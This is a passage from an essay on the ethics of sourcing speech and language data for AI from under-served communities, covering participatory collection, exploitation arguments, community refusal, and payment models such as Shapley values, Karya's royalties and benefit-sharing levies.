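Tattle's method was cheap in absolute terms. If all 23 contributors had attended all six workshops, their pay would have been about $4,200, including the extra money, or around $2 for each of the 2,000 prompts, before the cost of staff and counselling. But Tattle's funder, the MLCommons consortium, accepted the proposal only as a pilot, and Tattle learned that its approach would seem too expensive at a larger scale. Other firms win such work by quoting very low rates.

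Some of the work begins only after the community has finished contributing. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025) describes World Wide Dishes, a community-led collection of information and pictures about food. Its organisers avoided professional data workers because they wanted to reach older people and people from varied backgrounds. Afterwards, they had to verify that they could legally release the contributions, which included checking where the pictures came from. A small project with no budget for these checks may end up with data that it can't publish.

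Communities can also run out of people to do the work. Marivate argues that developers can now build models for small languages much faster than speakers can check them. Judging a chatbot's answers takes far more skill than checking a transcript, because the evaluator has to recognize when an answer is false, unsafe or culturally wrong. The same few experts are asked repeatedly, often without pay. Volunteers on long projects tire and drop out, which leaves some languages with much less data than others. Those who stay may be mostly emigrants or people with good internet access.

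This account is a selective survey by someone who has worked in the field for years, and it doesn't count how many volunteers leave. It is still plausible, so a developer shouldn't assume that a community that helped once will help with every new model.

Marivate discusses ways to ask less of people. One is to have speakers judge only the few test questions that best separate good models from bad ones. Finding those questions requires an initial set of human judgements, which the smallest languages may not have. Another is to build one carefully checked dataset for a local need and ignore the global leaderboards.

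### Unpaid work and decoration

Critics think that much participation amounts to free labour or good publicity. Sloane and colleagues, as summarised by Delgado and colleagues, distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. A company can get people's work while advertising their participation as justice. Someone who labels data or corrects a chatbot in a sense takes part in AI development, but may get no pay, credit or influence. Birhane and colleagues add in *Power to the People?* that "inclusion is not necessarily participation", because a person can belong to a group without getting to act in it.

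Teleki and colleagues cite the related charge of "diversity-washing", in which a developer adds a few under-represented voices to its data and changes nothing else. The review of 80 projects offers considerable support for these criticisms. Participation is little more than symbolic if people can comment on a system's interface but not on its purpose.

A little participation can be better than none, but only if the developer is honest about how little it is offering, for example by calling a two-hour interview "user research". Two hours with the right people can reveal a serious mistake, as it might have done with Swivuriso's English sentences. But Delgado and colleagues point out that weak participation can also do harm, by taking people's time for someone else's benefit or by giving a company an excuse not to offer more.

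Another reply is that full control over a dataset would take too much of contributors' time, and Tattle's experience supports this. That is a reason to let contributors delegate decisions, but not to take the decisions away from them. A contributor who leaves licensing to Tattle today could still want a veto if Tattle proposed to sell the list to an advertiser.

Unpaid work is not always exploitation. Masakhane's volunteers chose their own languages, learned skills and published under their own names. The charge of exploitation is much stronger when a company sets the task, keeps the results and could easily have paid.

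### The missing comparison

None of these projects compared participatory with ordinary collection at equal size and cost. The Swivuriso paper came closest to matching size. It trained two models on about six hours per language from each of three South African corpora (Swivuriso, NCHLT and the older Lwazi). One model had its lowest error rate with NCHLT and the other with Lwazi. But the corpora also differ in their speakers, recording conditions and kind of speech, and each seems to have had its own test, so these results are almost no evidence about the effect of participation.

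Without a proper comparison, nobody can promise that participation will produce a more accurate model than well-run ordinary data collection. The evidence is stronger that speakers improve a dataset when they write the prompts, question the labels and check the results, because in each of those jobs they used knowledge that the developers lacked. Finding out whether contributors have a say in how the dataset is later used doesn't require an experiment, because anyone can check the licence.

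A fair experiment would give two teams the same budget to record the same language. One would hire speakers to follow a finished plan, and the other would let speakers write the plan. A third group would make the test recordings so that neither team could tailor its data to them. The participatory team would probably record fewer hours of speech because meetings take time and money, so the researchers should also compare the datasets after cutting the larger one to the size of the smaller.

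If participation reduced the amount of speech collected, the effect on accuracy would depend on how many hours were left. In Swivuriso's tests on isiXhosa, the word error rate was 39.6% with 50 hours of training speech, 26.1% with 150 and 24.2% with 250. Better data would have to make up for about two percentage points if the total fell from 250 hours to 150, but more than thirteen if it fell from 150 to 50.

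## Is it fair to ask the group that is harmed to supply the remedy?

Even if speakers' help makes a dataset better, it may be unfair to ask for it. The developer built a product that works badly for them, and now it wants their time, voices and knowledge to put that right. The complaint goes roughly like this:

1. The developer profits from a system that serves the group worse than other people.
2. So it has a duty to correct the failure.
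3. The developer's duty does not give the group a duty to supply the means.
4. If the developer offers to correct the failure in exchange for data, it treats as a favour something it already owes.
5. So the offer is exploitative.

This is a good argument against some developers, but it doesn't condemn every request for data.

### Does the developer owe a correction?

Profit matters less to the duty to provide a remedy than to the charge of exploitation. A public hospital that makes no profit from its transcription software still has to do something if the software garbles what dialect speakers tell their doctors. Profit matters to the charge of exploitation because exploiters gain from the people they wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of an employer who refuses to hire someone because of their race, which is discrimination but not exploitation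 because the employer gains nothing from it.

The duty to make a system work for a group depends a good deal on whether its members can avoid using it. A company that has never offered its voice assistant in Hula has broken no promise to Hula speakers, and it can't support every language at once. A company that sells "English" dictation to a dialect speaker at full price owes that speaker a working product or a refund. The duty is strongest when someone else imposes the system. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* that speech recognition now affects access to public services, healthcare, education and legal processes. If the software garbles a job applicant's recorded interview, the applicant can't switch to a competitor's product.

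Some cases fall in between. OpenAI never promised Māori speakers a speech recogniser, but it used more than a thousand hours of their language to build one. It plausibly owes them something for that, though not necessarily a more accurate model. Some of them would rather it had left their language out.

Even a strong duty is usually a duty to stop the harm, and fine-tuning is only one way to do that. The hospital could have a person take the notes, which would protect dialect speakers even if none of them ever recorded a sentence. This supports the claim that the group needn't supply the means. A patient who turns down an operation can't blame the surgeon for not performing it, but can still expect painkillers. Similarly, speakers who refuse to record can't blame the hospital for not fine-tuning the model on their speech, but they can still expect it to protect them in other ways.

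### When is data a price?

The argument's weakest step is the claim that asking for data turns a duty into a favour. Suppose a lifeguard won't throw a drowning swimmer a rope until she promises him $100,000. Many philosophers would call this coercion, because he has a duty to help and is threatening not to. If he gets the money, he has also exploited her. A lifeguard who throws the rope and shouts at her to grab it is also asking her to do something, but only what the rescue needs.

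Providing recordings is often like grabbing the rope, because a developer can't train a recogniser to understand a dialect with hardly any recordings of it. The request becomes more like asking for the $100,000 when the developer wants more than the correction needs. If a pilot shows that 100 hours would be enough, and the company insists on 1,000 hours plus the right to build synthetic voices, it is using its own failure as leverage.

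A group can ask the developer to specify the smallest dataset that would correct the failure, and compare it with what the developer has requested. The developer should request any additional data under a separate agreement, which people can decline without losing the correction.

### Deals that benefit both sides

Exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them, which doesn't have to leave them worse off than before. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer drew attention to deals that help both sides and still seem wrong. A hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water is better off than if the seller had never come along, but worse off than if he had charged a fair price.

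In *Provocation*, Dalal (2024) imagines a case of this kind in AI. A technology company invites Thuy, who works to preserve Vietnamese culture, to label photographs of Vietnamese artefacts for training and testing its models. She might be very glad if the models stopped getting the artefacts wrong. But the company would end up with her expertise, and it hasn't looked into giving participants any ownership or control of the data or the models.

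Whether a deal like Thuy's is unfair depends on what a fair share would be, and philosophers disagree about that. Suppose a company needs recordings from 500 dialect speakers, each of whom would take part for as little as $40. The improved speech recogniser will bring in $200,000 after the company's other costs. The minimum payments total $20,000, which leaves $180,000 to divide.

If the two sides split this equally, each speaker gets $220. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) cites Ballantyne's view that a badly off party should get the largest share, which here means more than $220. Wertheimer's standard is the price in a hypothetical competitive market where everyone is informed and nobody is under undue pressure. Because there are millions of speakers to choose from, that price might be close to $40.

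None of these standards is entirely satisfactory. Under equal division, a hiker in the desert who values her life at $1 million would, oddly, seem to be exploiting the seller, because she gets 99.9% of the gain. Wertheimer's standard avoids this result and also rules out concealing what the data is for, as happened with the $5 "selfie game". But it allows very low payments where there are many speakers.

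It also matters why people would accept $40. Someone whose phone never recognizes their speech may offer recordings cheaply, or for nothing, because they badly want a phone that does. In that case, the company's failure has lowered the price of the data it needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a tourist whose hotel room has been burgled has to sell her phone to the only buyer around for far less than its normal price. On Hillel Steiner's account, the buyer exploits her because an earlier injustice, the burglary, lets him gain more from the deal and leaves her with less.

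Matt Zwolinski objects that profiting from an injustice isn't always exploitation. If an arsonist burns down a house and a builder charges the normal price to rebuild it, the builder has done nothing wrong. This seems right, and it helps show who may ask for data on ordinary terms. A university that offers to correct a company's recogniser is like the builder, but a company whose own hiring software has been rejecting dialect speakers is closer to an arsonist bidding to rebuild the house, even if the company was only careless.

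### If a company may ignore a group, can a poor offer be wrong?

A company that owes a group nothing has a neat defence of a stingy offer:

1. The company has a right to ignore the dialect altogether.
2. The offer leaves both the company and the speakers better off than if it did, and the speakers accept it freely.
3. The deal harms nobody else.
4. So making the offer can't be morally worse than ignoring the dialect.

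This is the non-worseness claim. It is awkward for critics because people rarely blame the hundreds of companies that have never tried to support a given dialect. Still, most philosophers who work on exploitation doubt the claim, and Wertheimer himself rejects it.

The defence often doesn't apply to data. A company has no right to ignore people on whom its system is imposed. A deal with 100 speakers also affects the language's other speakers, because the resulting model may let the police transcribe their phone calls. The defence works best for an optional product with a low risk of misuse, in a language that no company supports yet.

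Another reply accepts that exploiting people is no worse than neglecting them, but concludes that neglect may be worse than most people think. A rich company that could help a language community at little cost, but doesn't, might deserve some of the criticism that usually goes to companies that offer bad terms.

Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, appeals to the value of fairness to defend the ordinary view that an employer with no duty to hire badly off people can still wrong them by hiring them on unfair terms. Applied to speech data, this would mean that a company need not collect data on a dialect, but if it asks the speakers for data, it must treat them fairly.

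A published response, *Value of Fairness and the Wrong of Wage Exploitation*, argues that it can sometimes be morally better to hire worse-off people at apparently exploitative wages than better-off people at fair ones. A company with a fixed budget might have to choose between paying French speakers generously for data that slightly improves a French speech recogniser and paying speakers of a small language badly for data to build their first one. The second option could do far more good and still be unfair to the people who accept it.

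An unfair deal can therefore be both wrong and better than nothing, so outsiders have good reason to press the company for better terms but less reason to block the deal. Allen Wood warns that blocking it may leave vulnerable people to "an even worse fate than being exploited". A minimum standard helps if the company would rather meet it than leave, as it might if it has promised a government to support the language. If the company would drop the language instead, speakers lose an offer they wanted.

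Wood's alternative is to make people less vulnerable in the first place, as public money did for Te Hiku Media.

### Two standards from medical research

Medical researchers have argued for decades about what they owe to the people they study. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) recommends applying to AI the principle of justice in the Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics. Under this principle, people should share the burdens and benefits of research fairly. Two standards for clinical trials in poorer countries are meant to make the principle more specific.

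Under the older standard, called reasonable availability, if a trial shows that a drug works, the sponsor should make it available to the population that helped test it. *Perspectives of stakeholders on post-trial access arrangements in Ethiopia* describes international guidelines that give a duty of this kind to sponsors, researchers, the host government and others.

Sponsors have often failed to make new drugs available in the countries that hosted their trials. *Evaluation of Drug Trials in High-, Middle-, and Low-Income Countries* followed new drugs approved in the United States and found that only 15% gained approval within five years in every country that had hosted their trials. Of the host countries, 31% had access within five years to the drugs they had helped test, and access was lowest in Africa.

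After a meeting in Malawi, more than 30 researchers from Africa and the United States proposed a different standard, called fair benefits. *Moral Standards for Research in Developing Countries* (2004) calls reasonable availability "sometimes too stringent, and sometimes too lenient". Under fair benefits, the community judges whether it is getting enough. Mantell, reporting for the news site SciDev.Net, listed the treatment itself, training, better medical facilities and jobs among the possible benefits. *Benefit sharing* explains that reasonable availability fixes the kind of benefit people get, while fair benefits concerns the amount, with more for riskier research.

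The two standards can give opposite answers about a speech dataset. Suppose that 100 people from a dialect community of 10,000 make recordings:

| What the company does | Reasonable availability | Fair benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the dialect to a free dictation app and offers nothing else | Met | Depends on whether the community thinks the app is enough |
| Uses the recordings only in call-centre software, but pays for local training and jobs | Not met | Could be met |
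| Finds that the recordings don't help, and gives contributors nothing | Met, since there is nothing to make available | Not met |

Reasonable availability should be easier to achieve with software than with drugs, because an extra copy costs almost nothing and an app doesn't usually need a regulator's approval in each country. But an app listed in an app store is only reasonably available if it also runs on the phones people own, at a price they can afford, and understands them in conversation as well as when they read aloud.

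The fair benefits approach is more flexible, but it relies on bargaining, so a community with little leverage may get little. *The Fair Benefits Approach Revisited* objects that the approach takes into account only what the parties contribute and risk, leaving out past injustice and the purpose of the research. This is a serious problem for speech data, because a hundred people who each read aloud for an hour have contributed and risked very little by these measures, even if the company has served their community badly for years.

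Some burdens are also easy to overlook. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) notes that being recorded makes many people uncomfortable, especially members of a minority facing researchers who speak mainstream English. A developer could reduce this discomfort fairly cheaply by having speakers of the dialect run the sessions. The paper also lists ignoring Indigenous data sovereignty and failing to credit Indigenous experts as risks, and producing a good app doesn't make up for these failures.

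Neither standard addresses whether the developer already owed the community a correction. If it did, a working recogniser can't count as compensation for the recording work, because the community was already entitled to it. The developer should correct the recogniser regardless, and treat any benefits for the recording work as owed separately. No developer has harmed the Hula or promised them anything, so in their case a good recogniser could reasonably make up most of the benefit.

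### Reasons to refuse

Some people don't want the correction at all. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, Hassein (2017), a software developer who wants to abolish police and prisons, argues that Black people have no reason to help face recognition identify them. He supports the campaign against biased software in the abstract, but argues that the police and other powerful institutions will control most large face-recognition systems and will use better ones to watch Black people more closely. He cites the Baltimore police, who used the technology to identify people in the protests after Freddie Gray's death. Being hard to recognise might therefore give people some temporary protection.

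The protection is real but unreliable, because face recognition makes two kinds of error. A system that misses a Black protester in a crowd protects him, but one that matches him to a stranger's crime may get him arrested. Refusing to supply faces does nothing for people who are falsely matched. The Algorithmic Justice League, the campaign group that Buolamwini represents, describes in written testimony two arrests that followed false matches. Police arrested Robert Williams in his driveway in front of his wife and two young daughters, and Michael Oliver lost his job because of his arrest.

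Hassein also suggests demanding a ban on police use of the technology. This is the better part of his argument, because a ban would prevent both the surveillance and the false arrests. Unlike a boycott, it would also work no matter how many faces the company had already obtained elsewhere.

*Fitting the description* (2020) extends the worry, arguing that people should ask whether some systems should be developed at all before discussing how to make them fair. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) summarises Dasha Pruss's warning that face recognition is only a small part of "carceral AI", which also includes software that predicts reoffending and electronic monitoring devices. A dialect group could make the same case against a speech recogniser that would let the police search its members' phone calls.

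Communities may also refuse because some knowledge is restricted, such as stories that only certain families may hear. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "productive non-recognition" for cases where a community would rather a system did not recognise or record some of its speech, because of cultural protocol, privacy or resistance to surveillance. They regard mistrust of speech technology as a rational response to risk for communities with a history of being monitored.

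Productive non-recognition is hard to achieve. A steward can keep sacred stories out of the training data, but if the stories mostly use everyday words, a recogniser trained on everyday speech will transcribe them anyway. In the unlearning experiment, removing people's recordings did not stop a model from transcribing their speech. Leaving material out works better when a ceremony has its own vocabulary. Otherwise the community needs rules about devices, such as using a microphone that records only when someone presses a button, or banning phones at the ceremony.

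### What refusal costs other members

If the whole group refuses, the refusal also affects members who wanted the product to work. In *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), a study of how speech recognition errors affect American users, a participant from the Gulf Coast said, "I put on my white voice when I use it." Another, from Miami Beach, reported using a "non-Miami accent" on calls, which they described as how "normal people talk". *Unheard in the Digital Age* (2026) describes such voice masking as emotional labour, and warns that a transcript may misreport what someone said or replace it with "[inaudible]". Such errors could matter much more in a court or clinic than in a request for a song.

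Cunningham and colleagues argue that the damage can also compound. When people give up on a system, it receives fewer corrections and less speech like theirs, so it improves more slowly for them, which gives others a reason to give up. This is plausible for products that learn from their users, though the researchers don't measure the size of the effect.

The people harmed when a group refuses to share its data, such as those who can't type because of a disability, are often not the ones who gain most from refusing. Leaders who refuse on everyone's behalf should at least find out whom the refusal would harm.

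Individuals who refuse to contribute data face a different complaint, that they are free-riding. The political theorist Stuart White argues that when others take on a burden to produce a shared benefit, it is unfair to enjoy that benefit willingly while being unwilling to contribute in proportion. Someone who refuses to record a single sentence but uses the improved dictation every day seems to be acting unfairly in this sense.

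The complaint against people who refuse to contribute is weaker than it looks. Someone who refuses but still uses dictation takes nothing away from the contributors, who may also have been paid. The project needed only 100 people, so most of the other 9,900 couldn't usefully have contributed. And a person who objects to the technology and never uses it doesn't benefit from it.

Philippe van Parijs offers a deeper reply in a debate about basic income, arguing that people owe each other reciprocity only once they have what justice entitles them to. If the developer owed dialect speakers a working system from the start, those who refused are not taking advantage of their neighbours by using it. The neighbours did the developer's work, so any complaint about unpaid effort should go to the developer. The free-rider complaint is stronger in a project like Vavanagi, where a community pays for its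 own technology and no outsider owes it anything.

### Refusing in part

A group could limit what it gives, for example by supplying recordings for testing but not for training. Speakers could then show that a product fails them without handing over enough speech to build a new one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a small community can begin an audit with a modest test set, as long as the number of speakers and minutes of audio are published with the results. Community members would write or approve the test sentences and decide which errors matter most.

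Test data needs protection too. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that people are also exploited in the making of test datasets, including when developers take their data without their knowledge. A company could underpay for test recordings or secretly train on them. The community is safer if it keeps its test private, as Te Hiku does, and gives the company only its model's scores. It should also limit how often the company can ask for a score, because a developer that submits hundreds of slightly different versions can tune its model to the test. The main drawback is that a test doesn't correct the model, so the company still needs training data from someone.

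A group can also agree to some purposes and refuse others. A community could accept dictation and refuse speaker identification, for example, and this works well because the two need different models, so a developer could comply by not building the speaker identification model. It works badly where one model serves both an accepted and a refused purpose, since a recogniser that transcribes a patient's account of her symptoms can also transcribe a tapped phone call. The agreement then has to limit who gets the model as well as what the developer does with the recordings.

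Finally, a group can agree for a limited time. If the licence only requires the company to delete the recordings after two years, the group may gain little, because the company will keep the model it trained on them. The group gains more if the company also loses the right to train new models on the recordings. Developers replace their models often, so a company that wants the next one to handle the dialect would have to ask again. By then the speakers would know whether the first model had helped them and who had been using it.

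## How should contributors and communities be paid?

A group that agrees to supply data still has to settle what it gets in return. Money can go to the people who made the recordings, to the community whose speech the model learns, or to both. The choice depends largely on how the developer calculates the payment, and there are five main ways to do it:

| Basis | What the developer pays for | Who usually receives it |
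|---|---|---|
| Time | Hours worked or recordings made | Each contributor |
| Value of the data | How much the data improves the model | The dataset's owner, who may share it with contributors |
| Royalty on resale | Each later sale of the same dataset | Contributors, if someone kept records of who did what |
| Levy on revenue | A percentage of sales | A community fund, which can help people who contributed nothing |
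| Non-monetary return | Nothing in cash: free access, training, computing or co-authorship instead | Individuals for training and co-authorship, the community for access and computing |

Payment for time is the easiest kind to understand. Contributors know beforehand what they will earn, and they get it even if the model turns out badly. But some projects pay by the recording, which can mean lower hourly pay for the people the model serves worst. At the Speech Accessibility Project's rate of 30 cents a recording, someone who needs one minute for each earns $18 an hour, while someone whose disability makes each one take three minutes earns $6.

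Payment for time also gives nothing to the rest of the community, and it doesn't increase if the data later earns someone a lot of money. The other bases for payment are meant to correct this, but they require more measurement and record-keeping and lead to more disputes.

### The Shapley value

Suppose three communities supply datasets A, B and C to the same developer. On their own, A and B would each improve the developer's model by 6 points, and C by 2. Any two together would improve it by 8, and all three by 10. A and B overlap heavily, perhaps because their speakers have similar accents, so whichever is added second improves the model by only 2 more points.

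If the developer pays for 10 points of improvement, how should the communities divide the money? The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a general answer to such questions in the early 1950s. Imagine the datasets arriving one at a time, credit each with the improvement it makes on arrival, and average over every possible order:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 2 | 2 |
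| A, C, B | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| **Average** | **4** | **4** | **2** |

The averages are the Shapley values. For n datasets, the share of dataset i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ]

Here S is any group of datasets that leaves out i, |S| is the number of datasets in S, and V(S) is the improvement from training on S. The last bracket is the extra improvement from adding i to S, and the fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the datasets in S come before i.

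*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) lists four conditions that these shares meet: the shares add up to the whole improvement, datasets that contribute equally get equal shares, a dataset that never adds anything gets nothing, and shares from separate tasks can be added together. According to *Counterfactual Explanation of Shapley Value in Data Coalitions* (2025), no other method of valuing data meets all four.

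### Why similar contributors should bargain together

A developer has no obligation to pay Shapley values. It may prefer to negotiate with each community separately and offer only the value its data adds to the others'. It can tell A's owners that it already has B and C, which give 8 points, so A adds only 2. It can then tell B's owners that it already has A and C, and C's owners that it already has A and B. Each community is paid for 2 points, and the developer keeps the value of the remaining 4.

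If A and B negotiate as one, this no longer works. Without them, the developer has only C, which gives 2 points, so together they add 8 and can claim up to that much between them. Separately, they would get a combined 4.

C gains nothing by joining A alone, because together they add 4 points to B, the same total they would receive separately. Bargaining together therefore helps most when a developer could use one contributor's data in place of another's, as with speakers of the same dialect. Under the illustrative learning curve used earlier for data strikes, losing one contributor out of 500 would raise the error rate by only about 0.06%. Someone paid for that difference would get almost nothing, even though the product may not work without the 500 as a group.

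*Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) points out that when datasets are useful only together, by contrast, paying for what each adds when it arrives last gives more than the Shapley value. Suppose one group owns recordings and another owns their transcripts, and neither is useful alone. Each adds the full 10 points when it arrives last, so the developer would have to pay for 20 points but get only 10. In this case, joint negotiation mainly helps the parties reach a deal at all.

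A claim to 8 points is also a maximum, because the developer brings the base model, the computers and the customers. If the developer counts as a fourth contributor, without which the data is worth nothing, the same averaging gives it about 5.7 of the 10 points, A and B about 1.7 each, and C 1. A and B still gain by joining forces, which raises their combined share from about 3.3 points to 4.

### Where the Shapley value breaks down

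Calculating the shares exactly requires the developer to measure the model's performance on every possible group of datasets. The number of groups rises from eight for three datasets, counting the empty group, to more than a million for 20. Developers can instead estimate the shares from a sample of random orderings of the datasets, and *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* uses 64. Even so, *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing* (2025) is intended for a few parties with large datasets, such as hospitals, and its larger test has ten parties.

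The shares also depend on how the developer measures improvement. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) found that most people's payouts varied greatly with the measure chosen, even among reasonable measures. In a speech project, recordings from someone with a severe disability might add little to average accuracy but a great deal to accuracy for the worst-served speakers. Because the choice of measure partly determines who gets paid, the parties should agree on it before anyone knows the results.

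Contributors can also manipulate payments by misreporting their costs. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* shows that a seller can gain from this both under Shapley payments and when each seller is paid for the value its data adds to all the other sellers' data.

Payments based on the Shapley value reward only data, so a speaker who made no recordings gets no money, however much the model affects them. The method seems most useful for dividing money between a handful of communities. Within a community, paying people by the hour is cheaper to administer and much easier to explain to anyone who asks why a neighbour got more.

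### What data deals pay now

Most of the money currently goes to whoever assembled the data. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, collected 73 publicly known deals in which companies licensed data for AI. The disclosed payments totaled $677.3 million. Only six deals mentioned sharing revenue with the people who made the content, and only one of those had a publicly known amount, $2,500, which is less than $4 for every million dollars disclosed.

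In January 2024, for example, Reddit signed data licences worth $203 million in total over two to three years, with no share for the volunteers who wrote the posts. The sample of 73 deals leans towards large American deals in English, and 57 have no disclosed amount. Creators may therefore have received more than the public record shows, but it would have to be far more to change the conclusion that they receive little of the money.

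Many of these deals paid a lump sum. A lump sum protects the seller if the product fails, but people who don't know what their data is worth can sell it for very little. In Cullen's *Who Gets to Own the Data That Builds AI?* (2026), E.M. Lewis-Jong of Mozilla Data Collective gives the example of a student who might sell unlimited use of a clone of their voice for a few hundred pounds, not knowing that unionised voice actors charge thousands.

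Jia and colleagues propose "data unions" that form around a particular task, sell their data as a bundle and divide the proceeds, perhaps by Shapley value. They have no working pilot, and they concede that unions may not stop prices from collapsing when data is abundant and interchangeable.

### Karya's wages and royalties

Karya, an Indian non-profit, has the best-documented system that combines payment for time with royalties. It hires mostly low-income people to produce speech and other language data on their phones, and sells the data to clients such as Google and Microsoft.

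In 2023 Time magazine reported that Karya paid about $5 an hour for reading aloud, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, plus a 50% bonus for recordings that passed an accuracy check. One worker, Chandrika, earned $31.30 in about six hours, roughly what she made in a month of teaching after bus fares. According to NDTV, by February 2026 Karya paid $10 an hour for harder work, such as subtitling, and up to $25 for some specialised tasks.

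Karya's co-founder Manu Chopra told Samarthya-Howard in *A conversation with Manu Chopra of Karya* (2025) that when a client pays $100 for a dataset, about $75 goes to the workers on average and $25 covers Karya's costs. If a second client buys the same dataset for $100, all of it goes to the workers as royalties, because the first sale covered the costs. *Time* reported that Karya divides this money among the workers according to the hours each person worked.

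Royalties have been small. When *Time* published its report, Karya had distributed $116,000 in royalties to around 4,000 workers, or about $29 each. It had also paid nearly $800,000 in wages, so royalties had added roughly 15% to what workers earned. The reporter met no one who had received royalties, because the workers in the villages he visited had only just started.

Royalties also depend on keeping the data closed. About 48,000 people worked on Project Vaani, a collection of Indian dialects that Karya describes as open-sourced. Nobody needs to buy a dataset that is free to download, so those workers should expect little beyond their wages. Anyone can use the data to build tools in the workers' dialects. That may well be a good bargain for the speakers as a whole, but the workers give up royalties for it.

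By July 2026 Karya had paid $4.42 million in wages and signed up more than 200,000 workers, an average of about $22 each, though some of them may not have done any paid work yet. Earnings vary widely, and one worker in Andhra Pradesh has now earned $2,762. Karya once planned to move people on after they had earned $1,500, but none of its first 30,000 workers reached that sum.

Karya also reports that it raised workers' annual incomes by an average of 25.8% in the last financial year. That figure is hard to interpret because 72% of workers previously had no income of their own and the baseline is self-reported in surveys. The hourly rate is much stronger evidence that Karya treats workers well. The supply of work limits what they earn, and Chopra told *Time* that finding clients was harder than finding workers.

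Karya can pay like this partly because grants subsidise it. In 2023, they covered the salaries of all its full-time staff. A commercial firm that copied the arrangement would have to charge clients more or keep more than $25 of each $100.

### Mozilla Data Collective

Karya employs the people who make its data, while Mozilla Data Collective is a marketplace for existing datasets. The organisation that uploads a dataset sets the price and keeps all of it, and the buyer pays the platform a 5% fee on top of that price.

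The paid service is new. The platform did not yet handle payments as of November 2025, when the *Mozilla Data Collective Terms of Service* were last updated (Mozilla Foundation, 2025). Pangeanic (2026), a language-data company that joined as a seller, reported that paid datasets became available on 30 July 2026, though its own were not ready to buy at the launch. Karya was another early participant. Mozilla Data Collective does not appear to have published sales figures since the launch.

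The uploader, which may be a company, a university or a village association, keeps 100% of the fee, so a speaker's share depends on what the uploader has promised. If Karya sells a dataset for $1,000, the money goes to workers under Karya's own policy. Another seller could pay its speakers once, by the hour, and keep the proceeds of every later sale. Lewis-Jong told Cullen that the platform has turned down work that would break its rules on paying data workers. That is encouraging, but a buyer who cares about speakers' pay should still ask how much of the price reaches them.

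Sellers also bear the legal risk, because the 2025 terms make them responsible for enforcing their own licences. Mozilla may act against a user who breaks a licence but doesn't have to. Sellers also give the platform exclusive hosting of their data unless they opt out.

The 5% charge is low because the Mozilla Foundation is paying to build the platform. It has committed up to $10 million and had spent half of that by May (Mozilla Foundation, 2026). To recover $5 million from a 5% charge, the platform would need $100 million in sales, about a seventh of the total value disclosed in the 73 deals that Jia and colleagues found. Unless the market grows a lot, the charge will have to rise or donors will have to keep paying.

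### The rooibos levy

A levy can pay a whole community, including people who would miss out on wages or royalties because nobody can trace their contribution. The best precedent for such a levy involves a plant.

Rooibos is a South African shrub used to make red tea. The San and the Khoi knew about it long before anyone sold it commercially. South African law requires companies to share benefits with the people whose traditional knowledge they use, but the industry disputed whose knowledge it was, and the parties negotiated for about nine years before reaching an agreement in 2019.

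Under the agreement, processors pay 1.5% of the farm-gate price, the price they pay farmers for the unprocessed crop. The San and the Khoi each get half, through trusts. The first payment, in 2022, was 12.2 million rand, or roughly $700,000.

The levy provides a substantial sum for community projects, and no one has to prove which family first taught settlers to make the tea. But the amount depends heavily on which sales the percentage applies to. A payment of 12.2 million rand at 1.5% implies a crop worth about 813 million rand. The packaged tea sells for far more, so 1.5% of retail sales would have raised much more.

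The agreement also left some disputes open. Both peoples are spread across many communities, and families in the rooibos-growing areas have a particular claim, so a national council can't assume that everyone accepts its division of the money. The South African researcher Rachel Wynberg and others have argued that a levy does little to change who owns the land and the industry. Small-scale farmers from these communities grow only a small part of the crop.

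### The Cali Fund

The Cali Fund, which governments launched in February 2025 under the UN biodiversity convention, covers data that more closely resembles training data. Companies use digital records of DNA from plants, animals and microbes to develop products such as drugs. A company may use millions of these records from dozens of countries, which makes it almost impossible to say what any one record was worth. Governments therefore ask companies to pay the fund a share of their income instead of paying for each record.

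The proposed rate for company contributions to the Cali Fund is 0.1% of turnover or 1% of profits, according to the French biotechnology watchdog Inf'OGM. It applies to companies in relevant industries that meet at least two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in turnover and $5 million in average annual profits. A company with $1 billion in turnover and $50 million in profits would pay $1 million based on turnover or $500,000 based on profits. At least half of the fund's resources are meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities, according to CETAF's *Cali Fund*.

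A year after its launch, the Cali Fund had received $1,000. The money came from TierraViva AI, a British start-up whose head, Paul Oldham, had taken part in the early research for the fund, according to Devex. Ginkgo Bioworks, an American company, had been the first to promise a contribution but had not paid when Eco-Business published *‘Cali Fund’ aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*. A spokesperson for the convention told Carbon Brief that the start-up's payment showed the fund was "fully operational".

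In June 2026, eight countries and the EU called for governments and companies to work together more closely to speed up contributions to the Cali Fund (Carbon Pulse, *Group of countries seeks stronger business role in Cali Fund*, 2026). Governments were due to confirm or renegotiate the payment terms at their October summit in Yerevan.

The main difference between the two schemes is that payments to the Cali Fund are voluntary, so a company that pays gives up money that non-paying competitors keep. The rooibos levy is based on a legal duty and covers the whole industry, so no processor gains an advantage by refusing. Rooibos also grows in one small region and passes through few processors, whereas thousands of companies in many countries use DNA data.

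AI developers are much more like the Cali Fund's companies than like tea processors, so a voluntary levy on speech technology would probably raise very little. A compulsory levy could work in a country that made it a condition of selling there or of winning government contracts, but someone would still have to decide what share of a general-purpose product's revenue came from a particular language.

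### Payment in kind

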